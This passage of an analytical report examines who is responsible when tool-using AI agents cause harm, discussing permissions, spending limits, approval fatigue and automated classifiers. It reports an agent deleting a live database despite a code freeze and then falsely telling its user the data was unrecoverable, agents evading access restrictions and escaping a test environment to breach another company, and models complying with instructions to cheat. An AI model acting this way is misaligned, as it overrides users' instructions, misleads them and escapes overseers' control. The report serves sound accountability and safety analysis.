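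The surrounding software can record each tool call as a named step, which is much easier to inspect than a network's weights. If Matthias's elevator strands an executive, engineers may find only that many weights have changed. The invoice agent's log shows two account numbers coming in and one going out, so an auditor could find the mistake in minutes. To that extent, tools make an agent easier to hold to account, because more of what it does happens outside the model. A record of calls is also more trustworthy than the agent's own summary. In the email case, a list of the commands would have shown that the agent had reset its local software and deleted nothing from the provider's server.

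Hu and colleagues think that, besides raw logs, investigators need to know how the components depend on one another and what each party knew, or should have known, before the harm. A log read only afterwards also cannot stop an irreversible payment, so the researchers built monitors that follow an agent's steps and estimate how likely the run is to fail. In four sets of test tasks, the trained monitors did much better than chance, and some sorted the steps into categories that a person can understand. In the web-browsing tasks, for example, a poorly targeted search about a quarter of the way through had an estimated failure risk of 0.51.

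Hu and colleagues then trace such a search to the developer of the skill, who had not specified its limits. The monitor's warning doesn't justify that step. It shows that bad searches often come before failures, but not that this search caused this failure, and certainly not that the skill developer was careless. (Their proposal for calculating each party's share of responsibility raises separate problems.)

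Even a complete invoice log has no entry for the comparison that the agent never made, and it does not record why the agent omitted it. The log also stops at the lookup, so the firm has to ask the provider how the false number got there. Tool records therefore make it much easier to establish what happened and somewhat easier to establish who contributed, but they may leave the supplier without a full explanation.

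### Who is responsible for accepting a result

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule for identifying a responsible party from such a record. The rule comes from Promise Theory, which describes how independent parts of a system cooperate. Its basic idea is that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. A provider can offer a service, but the receiver decides whether to accept it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle, because the final choice always lies with whoever is furthest along the chain.

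Burgess applies the principle to each step of an agent's loop. The model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt. The software around it, which Burgess calls the agent, is responsible for accepting the model's recommendation, however inappropriate. A tool is responsible for allowing the agent's request. When the result comes back, the agent is the receiver again and is responsible for rejecting it if it is false. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain. Terms and conditions can move more of the risk to the user, though providers remain responsible for serious bugs.

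In the invoice case, the agent accepted the false account number from the lookup and then the model's request to pay that account. Burgess treats an agent as a proxy for its designer's intentions, so responsibility goes to the agent builder and ultimately to the firm. The payment service was downstream of the agent and is responsible for letting the payment through. The lookup provider was also a receiver, since it accepted the fraudster's edit on the basis of a password. Burgess doesn't discuss this kind of case, but his rule seems to make the provider responsible for accepting the edit. The outcome is harsh for the clerk, who is the end user but neither chose the agent nor saw the account numbers.

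This may not be fair when the receiver is software. A person who gets an unfamiliar account number can feel uneasy and ring the supplier. The invoice agent's software could reject only what its builder had programmed it to reject, which was a bad format or too large an amount. So saying that the agent should have rejected the number must mean that someone should have enabled it to. Read that way, the rule works well here, because the agent had both numbers and the builder could have added a comparison with a few lines of code.

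If the invoice had contained no account number, the agent would have had only one number, in the usual format, from the source it was instructed to trust. It could still have refused to pay, but neither the builder nor the firm would have had a particular reason to want it to. The Downstream Principle identifies who could have stopped the payment, but it doesn't establish that they could have known there was something to stop, which culpability also requires.

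Burgess's rule also faces an economic objection. Gabison and Xian discuss the idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. They note that users may be poorly placed to notice a defect in an agent and unable to correct it if they do. Similarly, a telephone check by the lookup provider could protect all its customers at once, whereas Burgess's rule gives every customer a reason to build its own check, which might cost much more in total.

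Burgess softens the rule with several concessions. He says that negligence on either side can shift the blame, and that a tool provider must make its best effort to do what it advertised. He also accepts that in a complicated system there may be no traceable connection between a decision and any particular person. These concessions are sensible, but they reduce the principle to a presumption that the receiver should have checked, which the receiver can rebut by showing that it had no way of knowing. This presumption would still be useful, because builders would know that they may have to defend every result their agents accept.

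### What would settle the question

To know whether tools widen the gap, we would need to know how many harms come from combinations of tools that no party could have anticipated. None of these studies gives that figure. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples rather than measuring rates. Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliably agents did test tasks and left out deliberate attacks. The monitors that Hu and colleagues built predict task failures, which may harm nobody.

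Researchers could start by collecting real incidents with complete records of the tool calls and plugin versions. They could then replay each incident with one component changed, many times because the same agent may act differently on each run. This would help them find out whether the harm depended on the combination of components.

It would be harder to find out what the parties could have anticipated, since almost any accident looks foreseeable once we know about it. Researchers could show the agent's instructions, tools and task to engineers who hadn't heard about the incident, and ask them what might go wrong and how to prevent it. If the engineers usually described the kind of harm that occurred and a workable precaution, tools would mainly have made the problem of many hands worse. If they regularly missed the harm, that would be good evidence that tools create true gaps. To tell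 whether the tools had made any difference, researchers would also need to compare agents with many changeable plugins to agents with a few fixed tools.

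## Whether control over interfaces and permissions restores responsibility

People may regain some of the control they lose when a model learns by deciding what it can do with its tools. Somebody decided that the invoice agent could make payments, and the firm decided that it could make them without approval up to £50,000, although nobody decided that it should rely on the lookup when the invoice showed a different account number.

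### The argument from permissions

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Nobody chose what the agent learned to do.
2. Somebody chose which calls it can make, and within what limits.
3. If software outside the model enforces those limits, the agent cannot exceed them, whatever it has learned.
4. So there is a worst outcome that the agent can cause, and whoever set the limits could have worked it out beforehand.
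5. That person could also foresee the kinds of harm that are possible within the limits, though not when they would happen.
6. People who decide to expose others to foreseeable kinds of harm have to answer for them.
7. So somebody has to answer for any harm that the agent causes within its limits.

Step 2 is close to Matthias's concession that the designer of a neural network still defines its inputs and outputs. For an agent, the outputs that matter most are tool calls, and whoever defines those calls decides whether the agent can move money. A list of permissions also serves part of the purpose that Matthias assigned to the operating manual. An operator can learn from it what the agent can't do, though not what it will do, and those limits hold however much the agent's behaviour changes.

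Step 6 relies on Himmelreich's argument about the drone commander, so it establishes only answerability. To show that the firm is culpable, we would have to show that £50,000 was too high a limit, given what the firm knew and what a lower limit would have cost it.

### Ten thousand invoices a month

Suppose the firm gets 10,000 invoices a month, its agent makes one wrong payment in every 1,000, and the account holds £2 million. The agent will make about ten wrong payments a month. If the average invoice is £200, they will cost about £2,000, which the firm might accept. But nothing prevents the agent from sending out all £2 million in an afternoon.

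The firm now lets the agent make payments of up to £500 each without approval and caps the total of these payments at £5,000 a day. Ten wrong payments of at most £500 each come to at most £5,000 a month. The actual total would probably be much lower. The daily cap allows at most £150,000 of unapproved payments in a 30-day month. If large and small payments go wrong equally often, the firm should expect to lose about a thousandth of that, or £150.

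| | Unrestricted payment | £500 per unapproved payment, £5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unapproved loss in a month, at one error per 1,000 | About £2,000 if the average invoice is £200 | At most £5,000 with any mix of invoices |
| Largest possible unapproved loss in a day, at any error rate | £2 million | £5,000 |
| Largest possible unapproved loss in three weeks | £2 million, plus whatever the firm adds to the account | £105,000 |

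The monthly figure of £5,000 is a forecast that depends on the error rate, which the firm can only estimate from past payments and tests. That rate could rise overnight if a fraudster got into the lookup. The daily figure of £5,000 is a guarantee that the agent cannot lose more than that in a day without someone's approval, even if every payment it makes is wrong. The guarantee holds only if the software enforces the limit correctly and the agent has no other way to reach the money.

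Matthias dismissed statistics about reliable elevators because they are no guarantee against errors. A spending limit doesn't prevent errors either, but it guarantees that they stay below a certain size. It also gives the firm less of an excuse, because even if nobody foresaw a particular jump in the error rate, the firm had already decided that it could risk £5,000 a day.

The guarantee covers only one day. In the original case the supplier took three weeks to report the missing money, and over that time the agent could lose £105,000 without breaking either limit. To know its worst case, a firm therefore also has to know how quickly it would notice a problem.

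### Ways to narrow what an agent can do

The builder can often do more by giving the agent a narrower tool than by setting a spending limit. If a payment tool accepts an account number and an amount, the model chooses both. The builder could instead supply a tool that accepts only an invoice number, and write ordinary code that takes the account number from a list the firm has checked. The model might still pick the wrong invoice, but it could no longer send money to an account that isn't on the list. This replaces a piece of learned behaviour with a rule written by an identifiable person, who can be asked about it if it is bad.

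Security engineers also follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has up-to-date documentation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that the principle is harder to apply to agents than to other software because an agent chooses its own plan, and different plans need different permissions. An agent writing a report could process the records on the firm's computers or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. The builder can't work out the minimum access without deciding which plan is acceptable.

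Another precaution is to keep passwords and keys away from the agent. In one design that Zhou and Zhang describe, a separate custodian holds them, so an attacker can't steal them by tricking the model. The user approves an exact description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation.

Spending limits are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent with a daily limit of £5,000 has already spent £4,700 and requests two payments of £300 at once. If the software checks each request separately, it finds £300 left both times, approves both and ends the day at £5,300. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that avoids this by setting the money aside against both the single-payment limit and the total before issuing a single-use credential. Single-use credentials may also help with another problem that Zhou and Zhang mention. If the connection fails just after a payment,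 the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and may pay again.

Limits can also depend on whether an action is reversible. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of request to its IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of the tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

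When an action does need approval, IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, and refusal by default if no supervisor can be reached. The next section covers how well people check such requests. In the invoice case, an approval step would have helped only if the clerk's screen had shown both account numbers.

Logs can show whether an agent's limits are stopping it, though they don't limit it themselves. If the software records the calls it blocks, and the agent tries to exceed its limit every day for a month, the firm can hardly claim later that it had no warning. A log that shows no problems is less informative, because an agent may pay invoices correctly for a year while having permission to empty the account. Zhou and Zhang argue that researchers who evaluate agents should examine the unauthorised actions an agent could still take as well as the actions it took.

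### Singapore's framework

Singapore has based official guidance on this approach. It launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the framework as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a revised version in May, after more than 60 companies had commented.

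IMDA tells organisations to "bound risks through design" and to prefer limits that software enforces over instructions to the model. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should make it impossible for the agent to call it, because a model may ignore a written instruction. For risks that are hard to express as fixed rules, such as harmful content, IMDA accepts that another model may be the better safeguard. It recommends extra monitoring or human review for limits that are less reliable.

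The framework also links permissions to people. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervisor, a user or a department. Its permissions should normally expire and should not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than she has, so a clerk who can approve payments of up to £1,000 could not let an agent pay £10,000.

One of IMDA's examples closely matches the argument from permissions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and limits the total transfer to the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, only reference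 codes for the employees. If the agent overpays someone without exceeding the limit, we know who set the limit, when, and what it was.

IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It also says that some risk will always remain and the organisation must decide whether it is acceptable. This fits steps 5 and 6 fairly well, since an organisation that has accepted a risk can't easily disown the result. But IMDA also warns that several agents working together may behave in ways that testing each one alone could not predict. Neither IMDA nor the argument from permissions explains why a deployer should answer for a kind of harm it couldn't have foreseen. It may still be sensible to hold the deployer accountable so that it chooses its agents carefully.

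### What delegation credentials add

Outsiders can't see the limits a firm sets inside its own software. When the invoice agent requests a payment, the payment service can verify the firm's credentials, but not whether the firm authorised an agent to use them or up to what amount.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose to fix this by extending the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their scheme uses three digital tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and may also describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when its authority ends. A service can check all three before acting.

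Their main example is an agent that books a holiday. Under the scheme, the booking service stores the user's card and enforces her spending limit, so she doesn't have to paste her card number into the conversation and rely on the model to stay within her budget and resist anyone who tries to trick it. Companies are already building similar systems for payments. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's lets merchants verify an agent's identity.

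If a delegation token had capped payments at £500, the payment service would have refused to send £40,000 even if the firm's own software had let the request through. If the token had allowed £50,000, as the firm did, the payment would have been properly authorised and still have gone to a fraudster, because the token shows that the agent had permission to pay, not that the account belonged to the supplier.

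Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a digital key proves only that someone has the key. Their system checks the owner's biometric data before the agent will run, and gives other parties a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the code its owner registered. They argue that agents should be bound to a person or organisation in this way and should not bear liability themselves. Such a proof would expose anyone who secretly replaced the agent's program, but it would not have helped in the invoice case, where nobody had tampered with the code.

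Both proposals help with chewing-gum problems, because they make it much harder for a firm to deny that an agent was its own or that it had permission to act. Neither can show that the person who signed was careless. They do provide better evidence for step 2 of the argument from permissions, in the form of a signed and dated record of who chose the limits.

### Harms that limits don't prevent

These controls work best when an agent has a few specific tools. Many agents have a browser or a command line instead, and IMDA notes that an agent which operates a computer can do anything a person could do with it. The invoice agent could bypass its £5,000 limit if it also had a browser logged in to the firm's bank account. Developers can add checks at a lower level, for example by intercepting the browser's requests to websites, but Zhou and Zhang explain that these checks work only as well as the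 firm's rules match the requests. The software has to recognise that a certain click is a payment.

With general tools, the worst outcome is so broad that knowing it hardly helps. "Anything someone could do online with our passwords" doesn't suggest any particular precaution except withholding the passwords. A firm that gave them to an invoice agent anyway would be careless. It is harder to call a programmer careless for giving her coding agent a command line, because the agent is useless without one. She knows that it could delete her files, and she can run it on a separate machine. But she can't list everything else that might go wrong, so step 5 is weakest in her case.

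Harm can also occur within the limits. A wrong payment of £400 is well below them, but it may leave a self-employed cleaner unable to pay her rent. The firm set its limits according to the losses it could afford, and the cleaner had no say in them. Other tools don't have a natural unit to limit, so a cap of ten emails a day still allows one that sends the payroll to a journalist.

Limits on what an agent does also don't prevent harm from what it fails to do. An agent that stopped paying invoices would stay within every spending limit while 10,000 suppliers waited for their money. Matthias's elevator harmed the executive this way, by not coming. The firm could set an alert for unpaid invoices, but an alert isn't a permission, and somebody would have to think of it separately.

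A different problem arises when people use a model to write the limits. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe in plain language which folders an agent may open, and a language model would turn this into formal rules for the user to check. They admit that the user may miss a subtle mistake, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing rules that are too permissive. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that derive the limits from the task description or predict what the user would allow. If nobody reviews these limits, step 2 is no longer true, because the limits are themselves learned behaviour. Somebody still chose to let a model set them, but that person may have little idea what the worst outcome is.

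The guarantee also disappears if the limit fails. Step 3 assumes that the software works and that the agent can't change it, whereas Shapira and colleagues' agents could rewrite their own instructions. Where an outside service enforces the limit, South and colleagues point out that everything depends on that service doing its job. Circumstances may also change between an approval and the action. A manager may approve a payment on Monday, and the supplier may report a stolen password on Wednesday, before the money leaves on Thursday. (The next section looks at how often limits fail in practice.)

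Finally, strict limits require a lot of staff time. At an average of £200 per invoice, a daily limit of £5,000 lets the agent pay about 25 invoices a day without approval, or 750 a month. Somebody has to approve the other 9,250, which takes 154 hours at a minute each, roughly a full-time job. Matthias saw the same problem with having an expert check his cancer program.

The firm could get more protection for less work by letting the agent pay freely into accounts the firm has used before and requiring approval for any new one. The £40,000 payment would then have stopped for a check, because the fraudster's account was new, while most ordinary invoices would have gone straight through. The agent could still overpay a regular supplier, but the firm would at least know where the money was. The firm's weakness in the invoice case may have been more that it limited payments by size than that it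 set the limit too high. A careful firm or builder could have realised that the size of a payment is a poor guide to whether it is going to the wrong place.

### Responsibility for defaults and changed settings

Builders often supply agents with default settings that the deployer or the user can change, which can make it less clear who set the limits. Suppose a builder limits an agent's payments to £500 and the firm deploying it raises the limit to £50,000. The firm should answer for any wrong payment that the lower limit would have stopped, because it chose the higher one.

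The builder still has to account for its decisions about how far customers could raise the limit and what to tell them about the danger. The firm can take over responsibility for a risk only if it had a fair chance to understand it. If the builder knew that its agent sometimes trusted a false lookup and left this out of the documentation, the firm didn't have that chance. The builder also couldn't defend itself by saying it had never investigated. Hu and colleagues judge what each party could have foreseen by what a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated, so that nobody benefits from incomplete documentation or poor testing.

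It also matters whether the default was realistic. A builder that sells an agent with a daily limit of £5,000 to a firm with 10,000 invoices a month can predict that the firm will raise the limit within a week. If the agent is only useful with a higher limit, the builder should expect to answer for how the agent behaves at that setting.

The opposite case, in which a builder supplies an agent with loose settings and the deployer never changes them, is probably more common. IMDA says that OpenClaw, the software behind Shapira and colleagues' agents, is permissive by default, and advises organisations to tighten its settings before use. A large company with a security team has less excuse for leaving the defaults unchanged than a shop owner who doesn't know that the settings exist. In the shop owner's case, more of the responsibility stays with whoever chose the defaults.

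Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, shows how much the details of permissions matter. By default, it can read files without asking, but it needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command. A programmer who approves a harmless-looking command today may therefore have approved it for next month, when the project contains customers' data. Tencent reduces this risk by having CodeBuddy ask again if a later command looks suspicious. It is reasonable to hold the programmer responsible for the uses she could have imagined when she approved the command, but it would be harsh to hold her responsible for all the others.

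Interface's policy brief on liability, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and proposes that responsibility should move from users to developers as users lose control. The brief builds on a paper by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, on who is best able to prevent harm. Interface warns that if less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents, believing they would be "off the hook". It therefore wants both users and developers to keep some responsibility, including a duty on users to configure their agents with care.

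Changeable settings increase this danger because a user can move an agent up the scale herself. The invoice agent would be somewhere in the middle of Interface's scale if every payment needed approval, and near the top if none did. Switching the approvals off shouldn't reduce the firm's share of responsibility, as it would if responsibility simply followed the level. The firm gave up its control over those payments, and like the driver with epilepsy, it has to answer for the decision it made while it still had a choice.

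The clerk's position is different. Suppose she is tired of approving invoices and ticks a box labelled "always allow". She has loosened the limit, but the firm chose to let her, and may have given her 9,250 invoices to approve in a month. IMDA suggests letting users set their own thresholds in addition to the organisation's limits. If the firm had done this, she could have made the agent stricter but not looser, and the firm would not have offered her the box.

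## How much control people have over agents in practice

The argument from permissions holds only if the people who limit an agent or approve its actions are really exercising control. Much of the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. Until recently, each command needed approval by default.

### What people do with approval requests

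Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure from the company, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful person would approve them too, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is one readable proposal, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen in the middle of the work. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger in it, so they would be expected to reject fewer commands than plans. Still, the difference suggests that they read plans and mostly don't read commands.

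Many users also stop permission requests from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain commands. Some of these rules allowed any command, and far more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

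People loosen their control as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that new users let Claude work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. The study describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from users setting up the product the way they like it. It also found that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

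These trends are compatible if experienced users now watch and step in when needed instead of approving actions in advance. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When the work touches other teams, he goes back to reviewing each action. This seems a sensible use of limited attention for code, where he can usually undo a mistake. It would work much less well for payments, because nobody can interrupt a completed transfer.

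Anthropic also tested how well people spot a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

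The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and programmers protecting their own files might read more closely. But the stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so low stakes can't easily explain why the testers got worse. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making the case for auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it rates as risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and 110 got past both the classifier and the testers.

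If the accounts clerk had to approve 9,250 invoices a month at a minute each, she would reach her fiftieth request before the end of the first hour. If one payment in every 1,000 were wrong, she would see about nine bad invoices a month. If she did as badly as the tired testers, she would catch roughly one every two months. Invoices aren't commands, so this is only a rough guide, but the firm would be unwise to assume she would do much better.

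### How approval can transfer blame without giving control

An approval that catches so little can still shift much of the blame to the person who gave it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, though here it is the technology's reputation that is protected, at the expense of the nearest person.

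One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing it. The automated system had a reading of the water level in the steam generator, but the control room didn't display it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was mainly to blame. The clerk in the invoice case was in a similar position, since her summary left out both account numbers, which the system had.

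In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. They reacted wrongly, and just over four minutes later the plane crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

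Approval requests can work in the same way. Once a person clicks "approve" on a displayed command, the software has worked as designed and the log contains a human decision. Anyone who reads the log later will see who approved the mistake, but not the 200 harmless requests that came before it.

Operators in crumple zones can be partly at fault, which Elish doesn't deny. A tester who approved a clearly dangerous command had the text on her screen and could have refused it. She had control in Himmelreich's strict sense, because in a real session the command would not have run without her click. But she wasn't paying attention, which few people can keep doing over hundreds of nearly identical requests. An organisation that relies on such requests can predict that its staff will often miss dangerous commands, even if it can't predict which ones. It is therefore to blame for relying on them, unless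 it had good reason to think its own staff would do better. The tester may deserve some blame too, but much less than the organisation.

Operators don't always become crumple zones. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25 radiation machine, where the technicians could not know about the overdoses unless patients complained of pain. By the time the story became public, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Better information on the clerk's screen would give her more control but also make her easier to blame, which creates an awkward incentive. Blaming her seems fair only if the firm also gives her enough time to use the information.

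When a classifier replaces the programmer's approval click, the programmer no longer takes the blame for failures they had little control over, but nobody chose which 11% of the dangerous commands the classifier would miss. Anthropic did choose to rely on the classifier, and it knew how often the classifier had failed in the test when it began making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. If a user never changed the setting, Anthropic is the obvious party to answer for a miss. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

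### Rules, examples and goals

People start to control an agent when they give it instructions, well before they approve any of its actions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether the way people give instructions affects how honestly they behave.

Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, with 801 people, those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Among those who delegated, honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

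| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose a set of example reports that were honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

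Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how bad people feel about cheating. To cheat with rules, a person has to write down that a two should become a six. With the dial, she only has to ask for profit, and she can tell herself and others that she never asked the machine to lie. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75%, which suggests that delegating makes some people less honest even when they have to spell out the lie.

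The dial makes cheating easier, but it doesn't seem to make anyone less culpable. The only way to raise the profit in this task is to report numbers that didn't come up, so anyone who understood the task and chose maximum profit knew roughly what she was asking for. For the example sets, the researchers checked this on a separate group, most of whom correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave. The participants had both control and knowledge, though the interface gave them deniability.

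The fall to 15% may overstate how many people would cheat a real victim. Participants may have thought the experimenters approved of an option marked "maximize profit", and with a few cents at stake, they may have treated the task as a game. Relabelling the ends of the dial didn't change the result, but this only partly answers the objection. The order of the conditions is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

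People now instruct most agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a goal. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the rate with rules. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

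Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded. Another 975 people acted as human agents, and many refused instructions to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply. Three of the language models complied with 98% of such instructions and a fourth with 79%. All four models are now old. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions worked best, but such a ban has to name the particular misconduct in advance. An employee can stop a dishonest plan by refusing, and shares the blame if they go along with it. When a compliant machine does the work instead, there is no employee to refuse or share the blame, so more of the responsibility stays with whoever gave the instruction.

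Suppose the firm's manager had told the invoice agent to get everything paid by Friday and not to bother anyone with queries. If it then skipped its checks, she could truthfully say that she never told it to. She would still be responsible, because skipping them was the easiest way to do what she asked. The builder would share the responsibility if it had offered her a setting for speed without saying what the agent would give up for it. But the participants in the study profited from the dishonesty, whereas the firm did not want to pay a fraudster. The study therefore helps explain how people can create the appearance of a responsibility gap for their own benefit, but is less useful for explaining accidents that nobody wanted.

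### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database of business contacts, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

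Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the model, and no software outside the model enforced it. The app, the database and the agent all ran on Replit, according to a Fast Company interview with its chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit was therefore in the best position to keep an agent that was still developing an app away from live data, but it hadn't done so. Claude Code has working approval requests, which users often accept with little scrutiny. Lemkin wanted to approve every change, but Replit gave him no reliable way to do so.

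Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quickly accepted responsibility, saying the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, which would enforce Lemkin's instruction through the agent's permissions.

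The agent produced an explanation of its own, that it had "panicked". This was much less useful than Masad's answer, because it identified nothing that anyone could fix. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which was false, and he recovered it. (The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, still speaks of permanent data loss.)

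The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It treated the affair as a social media storm and criticised him for believing the agent about the backups. That is a fair point about the hours he spent thinking his data was gone, but it doesn't make him responsible for the deletion. He had asked for the right precaution. A customer who builds software by chatting with an agent can't be expected to know that nothing enforces his instruction, and Replit could have told him so.

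### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI held nearly all the relevant permissions, since it trained the models, ran the test and decided what the models could reach. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. Hugging Face had no say in these decisions. It reported the break-in to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that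 OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own models were the intruders and said so publicly on 21 July.

Some people thought this first statement shifted the blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the message seemed to be "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The word "rogue" came from the news coverage. OpenAI's announcement didn't use it, but did describe the models as "hyperfocused" on their test. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company "completely reckless" for reducing the safeguards and not watching the models closely enough. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent", which is a milder view but doesn't rule out recklessness.

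OpenAI went further on 26 August, stating in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitting that it had missed a series of signals. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting around access restrictions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, agent activity caused an outage and the security team stepped in, but those leading the response didn't understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The tests resumed a few days later.

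OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It seems that people could stop a test before the incident, but it wasn't clear enough who had to do it.

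OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote "should have". Only "should have" admits fault, because "could have" means merely that an earlier response was possible.

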